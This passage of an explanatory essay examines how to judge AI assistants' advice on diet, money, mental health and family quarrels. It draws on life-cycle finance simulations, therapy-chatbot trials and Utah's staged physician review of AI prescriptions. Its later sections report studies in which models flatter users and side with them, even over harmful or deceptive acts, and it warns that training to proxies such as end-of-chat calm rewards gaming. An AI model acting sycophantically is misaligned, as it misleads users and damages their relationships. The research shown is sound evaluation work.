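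ACCORD is not a reason to drop HbA1c from the diabetes prevention trial, where it is also one of the measures. The participants in that trial did not yet have diabetes, and people taking drugs to lower blood sugar could not enroll. They were trying to lower their HbA1c a little by eating less and moving more. Abusamaan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 16 studies in which such programs reduced new cases of diabetes by 41 percent compared with usual care. This is direct evidence that improving the marker this way also improves the outcome, which is what a good surrogate requires. There was no such evidence for the approach in ACCORD, which used several drugs to push HbA1c below 6 percent in older patients at high risk of heart disease.

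A company that trained a diet assistant to lower users' HbA1c or weight would therefore need to specify by what means, for whom and down to what level. If it rewarded the assistant for every kilogram lost, the training would encourage the assistant to keep promoting weight loss after the man had lost his five kilograms.

### What carries over to the man's diet

The most useful practice to borrow from tutoring is measuring results independently of the assistant, on a scale or in a clinic. This works when the person has joined for that purpose, somebody has checked that the goal is safe for them, and the target has a limit.

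If the man weighs 100 kilograms, losing five would also meet the CDC's weight target, but the diabetes program gives people a year and he has six weeks. Weighing him again a year later, after he had stopped using the assistant, would be an unassisted test.

A student must eventually solve equations without a tutor, because the course is meant to teach that. It is less obvious that a man using a diet app needs to pass a test without it. If he keeps using the app for the next twenty years and stays healthy, he hasn't failed at anything. An unassisted test matters for him if he wants to learn to manage alone, or if the app may close or become too expensive.

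The man can't learn from weighing himself how much the diet was worth to him. About two-thirds of the people in each group of the diabetes trial missed the target. Some of them probably tried hard and failed, but others may have preferred to keep their family dinners and accept the risk. On the blood test, both count as failures. An assistant can tell the man what researchers have found about fast weight loss, but nobody is entitled to call him wrong if he prefers the second helping.

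### Testing AI money advice against an economic model

Financial advice could be judged against a more ambitious external standard, economists' *life cycle models*, which calculate how much a person should spend, save and invest at each age, given what that person values. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used one to judge GPT-5.2's advice.

The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI adviser and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated the lives of 1,000 people from age 22. For each year of each life, they picked a request from a real person of similar age, income and employment, replaced the figures with those of the simulated person, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the answer into dollar amounts. The simulation then applied that year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns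 before moving to the next year.

People who followed this advice would come closer to economists' broad recommendations than most people do now. A third of the survey's respondents owned no stocks, while almost all the simulated people did, mostly through diversified funds. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000, but nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), Choukhmane found this surprising because advice from such systems could easily have been what people wanted to hear.

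The advice did worse on job loss and retirement. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the recommended spending fell by about as much, even though they had savings meant for such times. In retirement, more than 98 percent of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4 percent of savings, the rate in a popular rule of thumb. Under the economic model, almost everyone would have withdrawn more.

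To call any of this a mistake, one has to accept what the model assumes. In its simplest form, the person chooses spending c in each year t to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

Σ βᵗ · cₜ^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here γ measures how much the person dislikes risk, and β, the *discount factor*, measures how much next year's well-being counts compared with this year's. Most people are somewhat impatient, so economists usually set β a little below 1. Choukhmane and colleagues worked backward to find the values that would make GPT-5.2's advice correct. They got an ordinary γ of 5.3 but a β of 1.034.

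With that β, well-being 40 years from now counts about 3.8 times as much as the same well-being today. If β were 0.96, it would count a fifth as much as today's. Few 25-year-olds would say that their happiness at 65 matters nearly four times as much as their happiness now. The other models the researchers tried gave similar values, but a longer, expert-written prompt lowered GPT-5.2's β to 0.99.

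The advice may allow for people wanting to leave money to their children, although few respondents mentioned that. Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that it may be usefully paternalistic, setting a high target because people tend to fall short. If so, the people who follow it most closely would have too little to spend, but a company that looked only at savings would count them as its greatest successes.

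The model contains other choices made on people's behalf. It treats spending as the only source of well-being, assumes that future investment returns will resemble past American ones, and leaves out insurance and housing decisions. It also doesn't allow borrowing, although "debt" was one of the most prominent words in what respondents wrote. The simulation therefore can't include anyone with a credit card balance, such as the woman with two cards and a car to buy.

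The standard also does not settle some disagreements. When the researchers added "I am a woman" to a request instead of "I am a man", GPT-5.2 recommended putting about half a percentage point less into diversified stocks that year. MIT Sloan notes that the model may have picked up a bias or may be making a reasonable guess about people's circumstances. The right share for a particular woman depends on how much risk she wants to take, which the assistant could ask her.

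### Savings that hide a debt

Ready cash came up in 84 percent of GPT-5.2's answers, mostly in recommendations to build an emergency fund, though only 6 percent of people had mentioned ready cash themselves. Building an emergency fund is sound advice for many people, but it can be expensive for someone who is paying interest on credit card debt.

Suppose the woman has £1,000 in a savings account that pays 4 percent a year and owes £1,000 on a card that charges 22 percent. If she leaves both alone, this is how things stand a year later, ignoring tax and the effect of monthly compounding:

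| | Today | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | £1,000 | £1,040 |
| Card debt | £1,000 | £1,220 |
| Savings minus debt | £0 | −£180 |

If she had used the savings to pay off the card, she would have no savings and no debt, and she would be £180 better off. But she kept the savings, so an app that tracked only those would show 4 percent growth.

She may still have good reasons to keep money in the account. Her lender might cut her credit limit in the month her boiler breaks, and a landlord may not take cards. Keeping the cash there costs her £180 a year, and only she can decide whether the comfort of having it is worth that.

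Automatic enrollment in workplace pensions shows the same problem on the scale of whole countries. Employers enroll new workers by default, and workers can opt out. Madrian and Shea studied an American company in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) and found that 86 percent of employees hired under automatic enrollment were saving in the plan, compared with 49 percent of those hired shortly before it began.

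Automatic enrollment raises saving much less over a working life than one would expect from new employees' contributions alone. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tracked the money in nine American plans. People often changed jobs, sometimes before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and many cashed out their savings when they left. Many also opted out of the scheduled increases in their contributions. The researchers estimated that automatic enrollment raises saving in the long run by 0.6 percent of income, and automatic increases by another 0.3 percent.

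Workers may also offset some of the extra saving by borrowing more. In *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (2024), Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues studied small British employers, which introduced automatic enrollment at different times. Each extra month of enrollment added £32 to £38 to the average worker's pension and £7 to debts such as overdrafts and personal loans, so new borrowing offset about a fifth of the saving. Workers also became slightly more likely to have a mortgage, but they defaulted on loans less often, so the extra debt doesn't seem to have caused them financial trouble.

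American evidence is more reassuring. *Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) studied civilian employees of the US Army. Four years after joining, employees whom the Army had automatically enrolled in a pension had contributed an extra 4.1 percent of a year's salary, with little sign of greater financial distress. The two studies suggest that pension saving is a useful measure of a savings policy, provided that borrowing is measured too.

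### Luck and investment results

Investment returns are recorded exactly and don't depend on self-report, but one person's return mostly reflects luck rather than the quality of the advice. Suppose good advice adds one percentage point a year to an investor's return, and annual returns have a standard deviation of about 16 points, roughly that of a broad stock index. Over ten years the advice adds about 10 points, but the standard deviation due to luck is about 51 points (16 × √10). If we compare a well-advised investor in one decade with an ordinarily advised investor in another, the well-advised investor does better only about 56 percent of the time.

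A company can average out most kinds of noise, such as job losses and broken boilers, by measuring many users, but a stock market crash hits every investor at once. Testing two versions of an assistant over the same period helps, though the result may still mislead. One version might advise people to put 80 percent of their money into stocks and the other 60 percent. However large the groups, the first version's users would then finish 4 points ahead in a year when stocks beat bonds by 20 points, and 4 points behind in a year when stocks trail by 20.

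Choukhmane and colleagues avoided this problem by putting every group through the same simulated job losses and market returns, so differences in wealth could come only from what people asked and what the assistant answered. Following the answers to women's requests led to 4.1 percent less wealth at age 60 than following the answers to men's. This doesn't show that the women got worse advice, because a safer portfolio is expected to grow more slowly.

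The advice also varied by chance. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the recommended share of stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation). Two people with identical finances could therefore get noticeably different advice.

### What advisers must do, and what carries over to money

Financial regulators have long had to judge advice without waiting to see how the market turns out. In the United States, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must act in the customer's best interest, and regulators judge the recommendation by what the broker could have known when making it. Registered investment advisers owe their clients a broader duty of care and loyalty. In Britain, a firm must ask about a customer's finances, experience and objectives before recommending an investment. The investment must meet those objectives,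 and the customer must understand its risks and be able to bear the losses. Since 2023, British firms have also had a general duty to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

These are external standards, but they govern how advisers treat people and mostly leave the goals to the client. If a client understands the consequences and wants to spend most of her money by age 75, a suitable plan is one that lets her do so. The rules also bind regulated firms, and a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that Tim de Silva, one of the researchers on the life cycle study, sees a possible conflict of interest. Assistants already name particular companies' funds without being asked. Their makers may have an incentive to steer people toward certain products, which a duty of loyalty is meant to prevent.

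A company could adopt part of this standard now by checking whether its assistant asks the questions a human adviser would have to ask. Only a third of the respondents in the life cycle study gave any dollar amounts when describing their finances. An assistant that recommends an investment without those amounts is guessing, like a tutor correcting work it hasn't seen.

Later results can carry over too, if the company has permission to look at all of a person's accounts together. For the woman buying a car, the most informative figures would be the interest and fees she pays over the next year, the payments she misses, and her net worth. Market luck hardly affects any of these if she has little invested, but random assignment would still be necessary.

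An unassisted test, such as asking a user to pick the cheaper of two loans, is useful if she wants to understand loans or will have to choose the next one alone. Otherwise, it measures a skill she may be happy to leave to the assistant, as many people leave their tax returns to an accountant.

The company would also have to ask her beforehand what she was trying to achieve. If she wants to owe as little as possible, and a year later she is still paying £180 to keep £1,000 in the bank, the advice probably hasn't worked. If she had said she couldn't sleep without some cash in reserve, the same outcome might be a success.

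## Mental health: clinical standards outside the clinic

Someone who sees a doctor about depression gets more help defining the goal than the woman buying a car, who has to decide for herself what her money is for. Psychiatrists have written criteria for depression, official guidelines recommend treatments, and a short questionnaire can show within weeks whether the symptoms have eased. Randomized trials can test whether a treatment caused the improvement. A licensed clinician sees how the patient is doing and has the patient's permission to recommend unpleasant things. A good clinic can therefore answer the six questions about schooling at least as well as most schools can.

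But people also take these problems to general assistants. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had. The assistant usually has no diagnosis or earlier questionnaire to go on, and no clinician to call.

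SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots built on language models. The reviewers listed 22 types of harm but could not say how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how much they affect people. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, more people thought chatbots hurt than help those who use them for social and mental health support, according to Yam's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (2026).

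### How the PHQ-9 works

Researchers who test AI therapy usually measure depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms: low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, being slowed down or restless, and thoughts of death or self-harm. People rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Clinicians often take a score of 10 or more as a reason to assess someone for depression. A fall of at least 5 points counts as a clinically meaningful improvement, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

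Suppose the man who lies awake over his email scores 3 for sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for concentration and 2 for feeling like a failure. His total is 10, but he has neither low mood nor loss of interest, and a diagnosis of depression requires at least one. If he starts sleeping well and is no longer tired, his score falls by 6 points, which is a meaningful improvement by the usual rule. But he may still be asking for reassurance about every email he sends.

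A total score can also hide new thoughts of death or self-harm. If a woman's answer about these rises from 0 to 2 while her other answers improve by 7 points, her total still improves by 5. A clinician would look at that answer first, but a company that trained an assistant to lower the total would reward the assistant for the 5-point improvement.

Besides fewer symptoms, people also want recovery to let them get back to work, see their friends and enjoy things again. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Compared with no chatbot, PHQ-9 depression scores improved by 0.47 standard deviations more with the therapy chatbot and 0.44 more with ChatGPT. But neither chatbot significantly improved well-being, or scores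 on a second depression scale that also covers how much depression interferes with daily life. The trial was small, so it could easily have missed moderate gains on both.

### Reassurance, exposure and the withheld answer

The man's fourth request for reassurance is the closest parallel to a student asking for the answer. Reassurance calms him within minutes, but in the standard cognitive behavioral account of anxiety, the relief also teaches him that asking makes the fear go away. He never finds out that the fear would have faded by itself, or that he could have slept without knowing what his manager thought, so he goes back to the app after the next awkward email.

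In exposure therapy, by contrast, the therapist and the patient list the situations the patient fears and rank them by difficulty. He then faces them one at a time without his usual ways of getting relief. This man might start by sending a routine email after reading it only once, and later send a blunt one without asking anybody how it sounded. His distress rises at first but usually falls with practice, and he learns that what he dreaded either doesn't happen or is bearable. This is one of the best-supported treatments for anxiety disorders and for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people often seek reassurance compulsively.

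In a made-up example, the man's distress is 7 out of 10 when he opens the app. If the assistant reassures him, his distress falls to 2 within ten minutes but returns to 7 after a similar email next month. If he goes without reassurance as part of a course of exposure, it is 8 after ten minutes but only 3 after next month's email. A company that measured distress at the end of the conversation would be misled into choosing reassurance, just as practice scores in the Turkish trial would have favored the plain chat window over the textbook.

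The parallel is close enough that a therapist might well want an assistant to stop reassuring this patient, but the therapist would have assessed him first. The email may have been rude, in which case he needs to apologize. Someone who keeps asking whether chest pain is serious may have an anxiety disorder or may be having a heart attack, and a woman who keeps asking whether her partner meant a threat may be in danger. An assistant that treated every repeated question as reassurance-seeking would sometimes withhold help from people who urgently needed it.

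A therapist also watches how the patient copes and can go back to an easier step. An assistant has only what the patient types. If he closes the app after a refusal, it can't detect whether he has gone to sleep or is in despair. The tutor in the Turkish trial had the correct solutions, but an assistant has no information about what the manager thought of the email. A badly timed hint from the tutor meant losing a few marks, whereas a mistake with someone who is suicidal could be fatal.

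Ordinary chatbot advice may also miss that exposure is partly about stopping a behavior. According to the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), eight studies found that people giving mental health advice suggested adding activities far more often than dropping harmful ones. ChatGPT also favored adding activities. If the assistant suggests that the man write down his worries before bed, that may just give him another way to go over the email.

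### The Therabot trial

The best-known test of AI therapy is a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on dialogues curated by mental health experts. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues randomly assigned 210 American adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104). Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

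| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

The waiting list column shows why tracking only your own users can mislead. People tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many get somewhat better even if untreated. Without the comparison, Therabot would have appeared to lower scores by 7.9 points, more than twice the effect the trial supports.

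The 5-point rule applies to one person's change, so it can't be used to judge the 3.5-point difference between the group averages. If individual changes roughly followed a bell curve, about 57 percent of the Therabot group and 35 percent of the waiting list improved by at least 5 points in the first four weeks. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved by about 0.8 standard deviations more with Therabot than on the waiting list over the same period.

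These are large effects for a chatbot, but the comparison was only with a waiting list, as in the Flourish trial. About 27 percent of participants were also getting other treatment. Participants still had access to Therabot at eight weeks, so the trial did not test how they would do without it, as an unassisted test does in tutoring studies.

Staff also read Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a reply, such as one that gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with the people supervising it. Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved studies. Anyone could already download other apps that their makers call AI therapists.

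### Stronger trials and smaller effects

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues), the largest test of AI therapy in 2026, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users had improved by 1.99 points more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, than students on the waiting list. They also reported better well-being than either other group, but Kai made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

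On the GAD-7, an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, Kai's users improved by 2.17 points more than the students in group therapy and 2.15 points more than those on the waiting list. The group therapy therefore did practically nothing for anxiety, and Kai's better result is no evidence that it could replace therapy that works.

Kai's advantage over the waiting list was still there three months later, but by then about 35 percent of each group had dropped out, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Like Therabot, Kai had human backup. The trial's press release describes a support team, on call day and night, that the system alerts when it detects acute distress.

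A trial of a less specialized chatbot had a very different result. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on 400 pregnant women and parents of young babies who received either a maternal health chatbot or a monthly children's book. After a year, the chatbot group's depression scores on the PHQ-9 were 0.23 points better, with a 95 percent interval from 1.05 better to 0.59 worse, and anxiety was no lower. The trial did not select people for depression, so many had little room to improve. Even so, it is closer than Therabot's trial to what happens when people simply have a helpful chatbot on their phones.

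Participants who used the maternal chatbot more were more anxious. Anxious people may have asked more questions, or the answers may have made them more anxious, as the account of reassurance predicts.

Pooled results are modest and uncertain. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes an analysis of 20 trials in which generative AI reduced depression by 0.21 SD. Under a stricter calculation, the data were also consistent with no effect. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found a larger average effect, 0.46 SD. But the trials differed so much that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a benefit of 1.5 SD to a harm of 0.58 SD.

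For anxiety, the analysis of 20 trials found no significant effect. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* puts the average effect at only 0.03 SD, so Kai's result is unusual. The six-month Mexican trial described earlier suggests that a purpose-built program can help for longer than a few weeks. It is much less clear that the program needs to be built as therapy, since the therapy chatbot in the small trial by Kuta and colleagues did no better than ChatGPT on any measure.

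A company could get a more flattering answer by asking experts to rate its chatbot's technique. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents from the company Limbic scored higher than licensed therapists on a standard scale of therapeutic skill. The higher scores may be a real achievement, but StudentBench is a reason to wait for patients' results before judging the agents.

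### Enrolled patients and unannounced ones

Therabot's researchers knew from the start who was depressed and how badly, and they knew how to contact them. A general assistant might encounter the same person while discussing a recipe. If she mentions that she hasn't eaten much lately, she may be busy, depressed or ill with an eating disorder. A dieting tip that suits one reader can endanger another, as the case of Tessa showed.

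Even the ChatGPT users in the trial by Kuta and colleagues are a poor guide to her situation, because they had agreed to talk to it three times a week as if it were a therapist, and none was being treated for a psychiatric condition. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues' warning that companion chatbots can be very engaging, but that nobody has trained or evaluated them for treating clinical symptoms. So a good result for Therabot is no reason to trust companion chatbots with the same patients.

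A company could narrow the gap by offering users the PHQ-9 in the chat. But if a user then reports thoughts of self-harm nearly every day, someone has to act, and a general assistant usually has no one to alert.

### Adding a clinician in stages

Utah has been testing a way to reduce physician review of AI prescriptions in stages. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

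In another Utah pilot, Legion Health's AI may renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but may not start a drug or change a dose. Patients must be stable, have a psychiatrist and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The AI must hand the case to a human if the patient asks for one or if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

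The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a physician to review each of Legion's first 250 cases before the prescription goes out. The AI and the physicians must agree in more than 98 percent of them, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 cases after the prescription goes out, with a threshold of more than 99 percent, which allows at most nine. After that, they check random samples each month.

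The second stage is much harder to pass by luck. If physicians would disagree with the AI in 1.5 percent of all cases, it would pass the first stage about two times in three but the second only about one time in fourteen. But even if none of the 1,250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 400.

Agreement with physicians is also a proxy, because it doesn't show how the patients fared. Legion has to report complaints and bad outcomes each month as well, and the state office checks the key figures, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outsiders have still found gaps in the state's supervision. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* notes that an earlier pilot with the company Doctronic had no plans for an independent evaluation. In April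 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the same pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The stages exist partly because review is expensive. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, and physicians check about one in ten renewals after the first stage. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each case, the average cost per renewal is $7.50 for checking all of them and 75 cents for checking a tenth.

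### What the same checks would cost and miss in chat

A physician can judge a prescription renewal right or wrong because it is a single decision. The same kinds of review are possible for a conversation about a bad week, but they would take more work and catch fewer problems, because the conversation may run to dozens of messages, none of them clearly wrong.

| Check | Cost in ordinary chat | What it would miss |
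|---|---|---|
| A clinician approves each reply before the user sees it | Long waits, and far more clinicians than a company could hire | Anything the user doesn't type |
| A clinician reads every conversation afterward | Users' privacy, and nearly as many clinicians | Harm done before the correction arrives |
| A clinician reads a random sample | Some users' privacy, and a small staff | Most rare but serious errors |
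| Software flags risky messages, and staff contact or refer the user | Staff on call day and night, often for false alarms | Trouble without alarming words, such as nightly reassurance |

Reviewing only a sample of replies can miss rare faults. In the Therabot trial, users sent about 26,000 messages, and staff corrected 13 replies. Someone who read a random 1 percent of the replies would have had an 88 percent chance of seeing none of those 13. Sampling is much better at catching common faults. If an assistant gives repeated reassurance in 5 percent of conversations, a reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations will see it about 50 times.

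Software can search every message for rare dangers, but someone has to read the alerts it produces. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8 percent of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none of these people needed a call. If only one user in 200 triggered an alert each week, and each alert took five minutes to review, an assistant with 100 million weekly users would still need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

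Legion's urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. That may be fast enough for a stable patient with a question about side effects, but it is too slow for someone who is thinking of suicide on a Friday night.

Referring people elsewhere costs a company less, but it helps only those who can get an appointment. The Utah office estimates that up to 500,000 of the state's residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Some of them presumably talk to a chatbot for that reason.

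### What a supervised program can borrow from tutoring

Later results can show whether a supervised program worked, much as they can in a tutoring study. The program has a score from before treatment, a standard scale and, in a trial, a comparison group. An unassisted test also makes more sense here than it did for the man's diet, because exposure therapy aims to help people manage without reassurance. But managing without medication or support may be the wrong goal for a patient who needs it long term.

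Such a program can also withhold help. If the man's therapist has assessed him and they have agreed that he will practice leaving emails unchecked, an assistant that declines the fourth request is helping him follow that plan. The therapist can check the next week whether the assistant withheld too much.

The warning about proxies still applies outside a program. Even without a clinician, a company can stop counting the man's calm at midnight as proof that its assistant helped him. But the case for refusing him depends on the assessment, the agreed plan and the therapist who checks on him. A general assistant that copied only the refusal would have none of these.

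## Relationships: no agreed standard and another person's interests

The woman who wants to end contact with her sister has no equivalent of the therapist's plan. No syllabus covers when to stop speaking to a sibling or whether a couple should stay together. A researcher could ask her later how she is, but families sometimes reconcile after ten years, so even an answer years later may be premature. A randomized trial could still show whether one assistant led to more estrangements than another. Apart from the woman, her sister knows the most about how things turned out, but she isn't an independent observer. The woman also can't agree to anything on her sister's behalf, though she can decide how she wants an assistant to treat her.

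### What a satisfaction score leaves out

Suppose the woman rates her family life 4 out of 10 on the night of the quarrel with her sister and 7 out of 10 six months later. The sisters may have made up, or they may not have spoken since, to her relief. Either could be the better result for her, but the score doesn't show which happened. A company comparing two assistants by this score might rate them equally even if one had reconciled families and the other had split them up.

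Scores for couples can also mislead when some couples separate. Suppose eight couples rate their relationship at 7 and two rate it at 2, for an average of 6. If the two unhappy couples separate with an assistant's encouragement, and researchers then question only the couples still together, the average rises to 7 even though none of those eight couples is any happier.

The message can also make the sister's life better or worse. If it makes the woman one point happier and her sister two points less happy, researchers who follow up only with users will count it as a success. Tutoring rarely has this problem, because one student's progress in algebra seldom does anyone else much harm. Researchers could recruit pairs of siblings or partners who both agree to answer questions, which would at least reveal the loss. They would still have to decide how to weigh one person's gain against the other's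 loss.

Paternalism means overriding a person's choices for their own good, so softening the message for the sister's sake also wouldn't be paternalism. An assistant that did this would need a different justification, closer to the one for refusing to help somebody hurt a stranger.

### How often models take the user's side

A family quarrel has no right answer that researchers can look up, so they have mostly studied how assistants behave. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often 11 models approve of what users have done or plan to do. An earlier version, released in 2025 under the same title, lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven models with downloadable weights from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The tests ran from March to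 August 2025, so all of these models are now old.

| Material | Items | Human answers that approve | Model answers that approve, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the crowd found at fault | 2,000 | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

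Cheng and colleagues describe the models' rate in the first row as 48 percent higher than the human rate. Their chart shows each model's difference from the human rate of 39 percent, so they probably mean 48 percentage points, which gives the 87 percent in the table. The rates in the first and third rows cover only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, 885 of the 3,027 answers to general requests did so. The models therefore took no explicit side in most answers, but they usually sided with the user when they did take one.

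The approval often sounds like balanced analysis. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. In an example from HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), a user had hurt a little sister's feelings by leaving her out of a party. The reply was that the decision was understandable and didn't mean the user cared for her any less.

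### Crowd verdicts as a standard

The verdicts in the table's second row come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took the top comment on each post as the crowd's verdict. This provides an external standard from strangers with no stake in the quarrel, and it is almost free to apply to thousands of cases.

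But the verdicts are about blame, and a person who is to blame for a quarrel can still be better off ending the relationship. If commenters decide that the woman insulted her sister, she has a reason to apologize, but she still doesn't know whether to stay in touch.

The verdicts also reflect the morals of the people who use the forum. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and think their human answers probably follow American norms. They got similar results with judgments from paid online workers, so the finding is less likely to depend on one forum's habits. Popular advice is also not necessarily good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, the raters who preferred AI answers to top-voted Reddit comments included teachers and counselors, although the topic was self-discipline, not relationships.

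The gap between 51 percent and zero is less striking than it looks, because the researchers selected posts that the crowd had condemned. Anyone who sometimes disagreed with the crowd would have approved of some of them. The models also differed considerably. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier test of eight models, found that they cleared between 18 and 65 percent of condemned posters, depending on the model.

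*Science* published the 2026 paper and later a letter objecting to it from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers as their baseline because many users expect an outside opinion. Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the exchange. The baseline seems fair for someone asking who was right, but less so for the woman with the sister, who asked only for help with wording.

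One test depends less on whose morals are correct. Researchers describe the same quarrel to a model twice, once from each person's side, and check whether it tells each narrator they are not at fault. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 quarrels and four newer models. DeepSeek's model cleared both narrators in 82.3 percent of quarrels through the programming interface but in 43 percent through the consumer app. ChatGPT's rate, by contrast, was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. A company that tests only the programming interface may therefore misjudge what its users see.

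Clearing both sides usually suggests that the model is favoring whoever is talking. But Klem and Peters required a one-word verdict, so a model could not answer that nobody was at fault or that it needed the other person's account. A model could also pass the test by condemning everyone.

### Agreement and the willingness to apologize

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults to test how such approval affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had found them at fault, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

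Afterward, people rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing something about themselves.

| Difference between approving and disapproving replies | First imagined quarrel study | Second imagined quarrel study | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

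In the imagined quarrels, people also wrote a message to the other person. Three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an approving one. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed the effect on their judgment.

People rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the source more, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions. They were about equally likely to call the approving and disapproving models objective, so many apparently didn't notice the flattery. A company that judged advice by these ratings would therefore have picked the approving model.

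The experiments are good evidence that an assistant's stance can change how people see their own quarrels. It is less clear how much of the change came from flattery, because the comparison was with a model that disapproved of whatever the person had done. Some of the difference may have come from the disapproval making people feel worse about themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

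Willingness to apologize isn't always a good result either. In the third experiment nobody knew who had been at fault, because the researchers looked for people with ambiguous quarrels and decided at random whether the model would condemn them. Some of those who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The researchers also measured intentions within minutes, so we don't know whether anyone apologized or whether the other person welcomed it.

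### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

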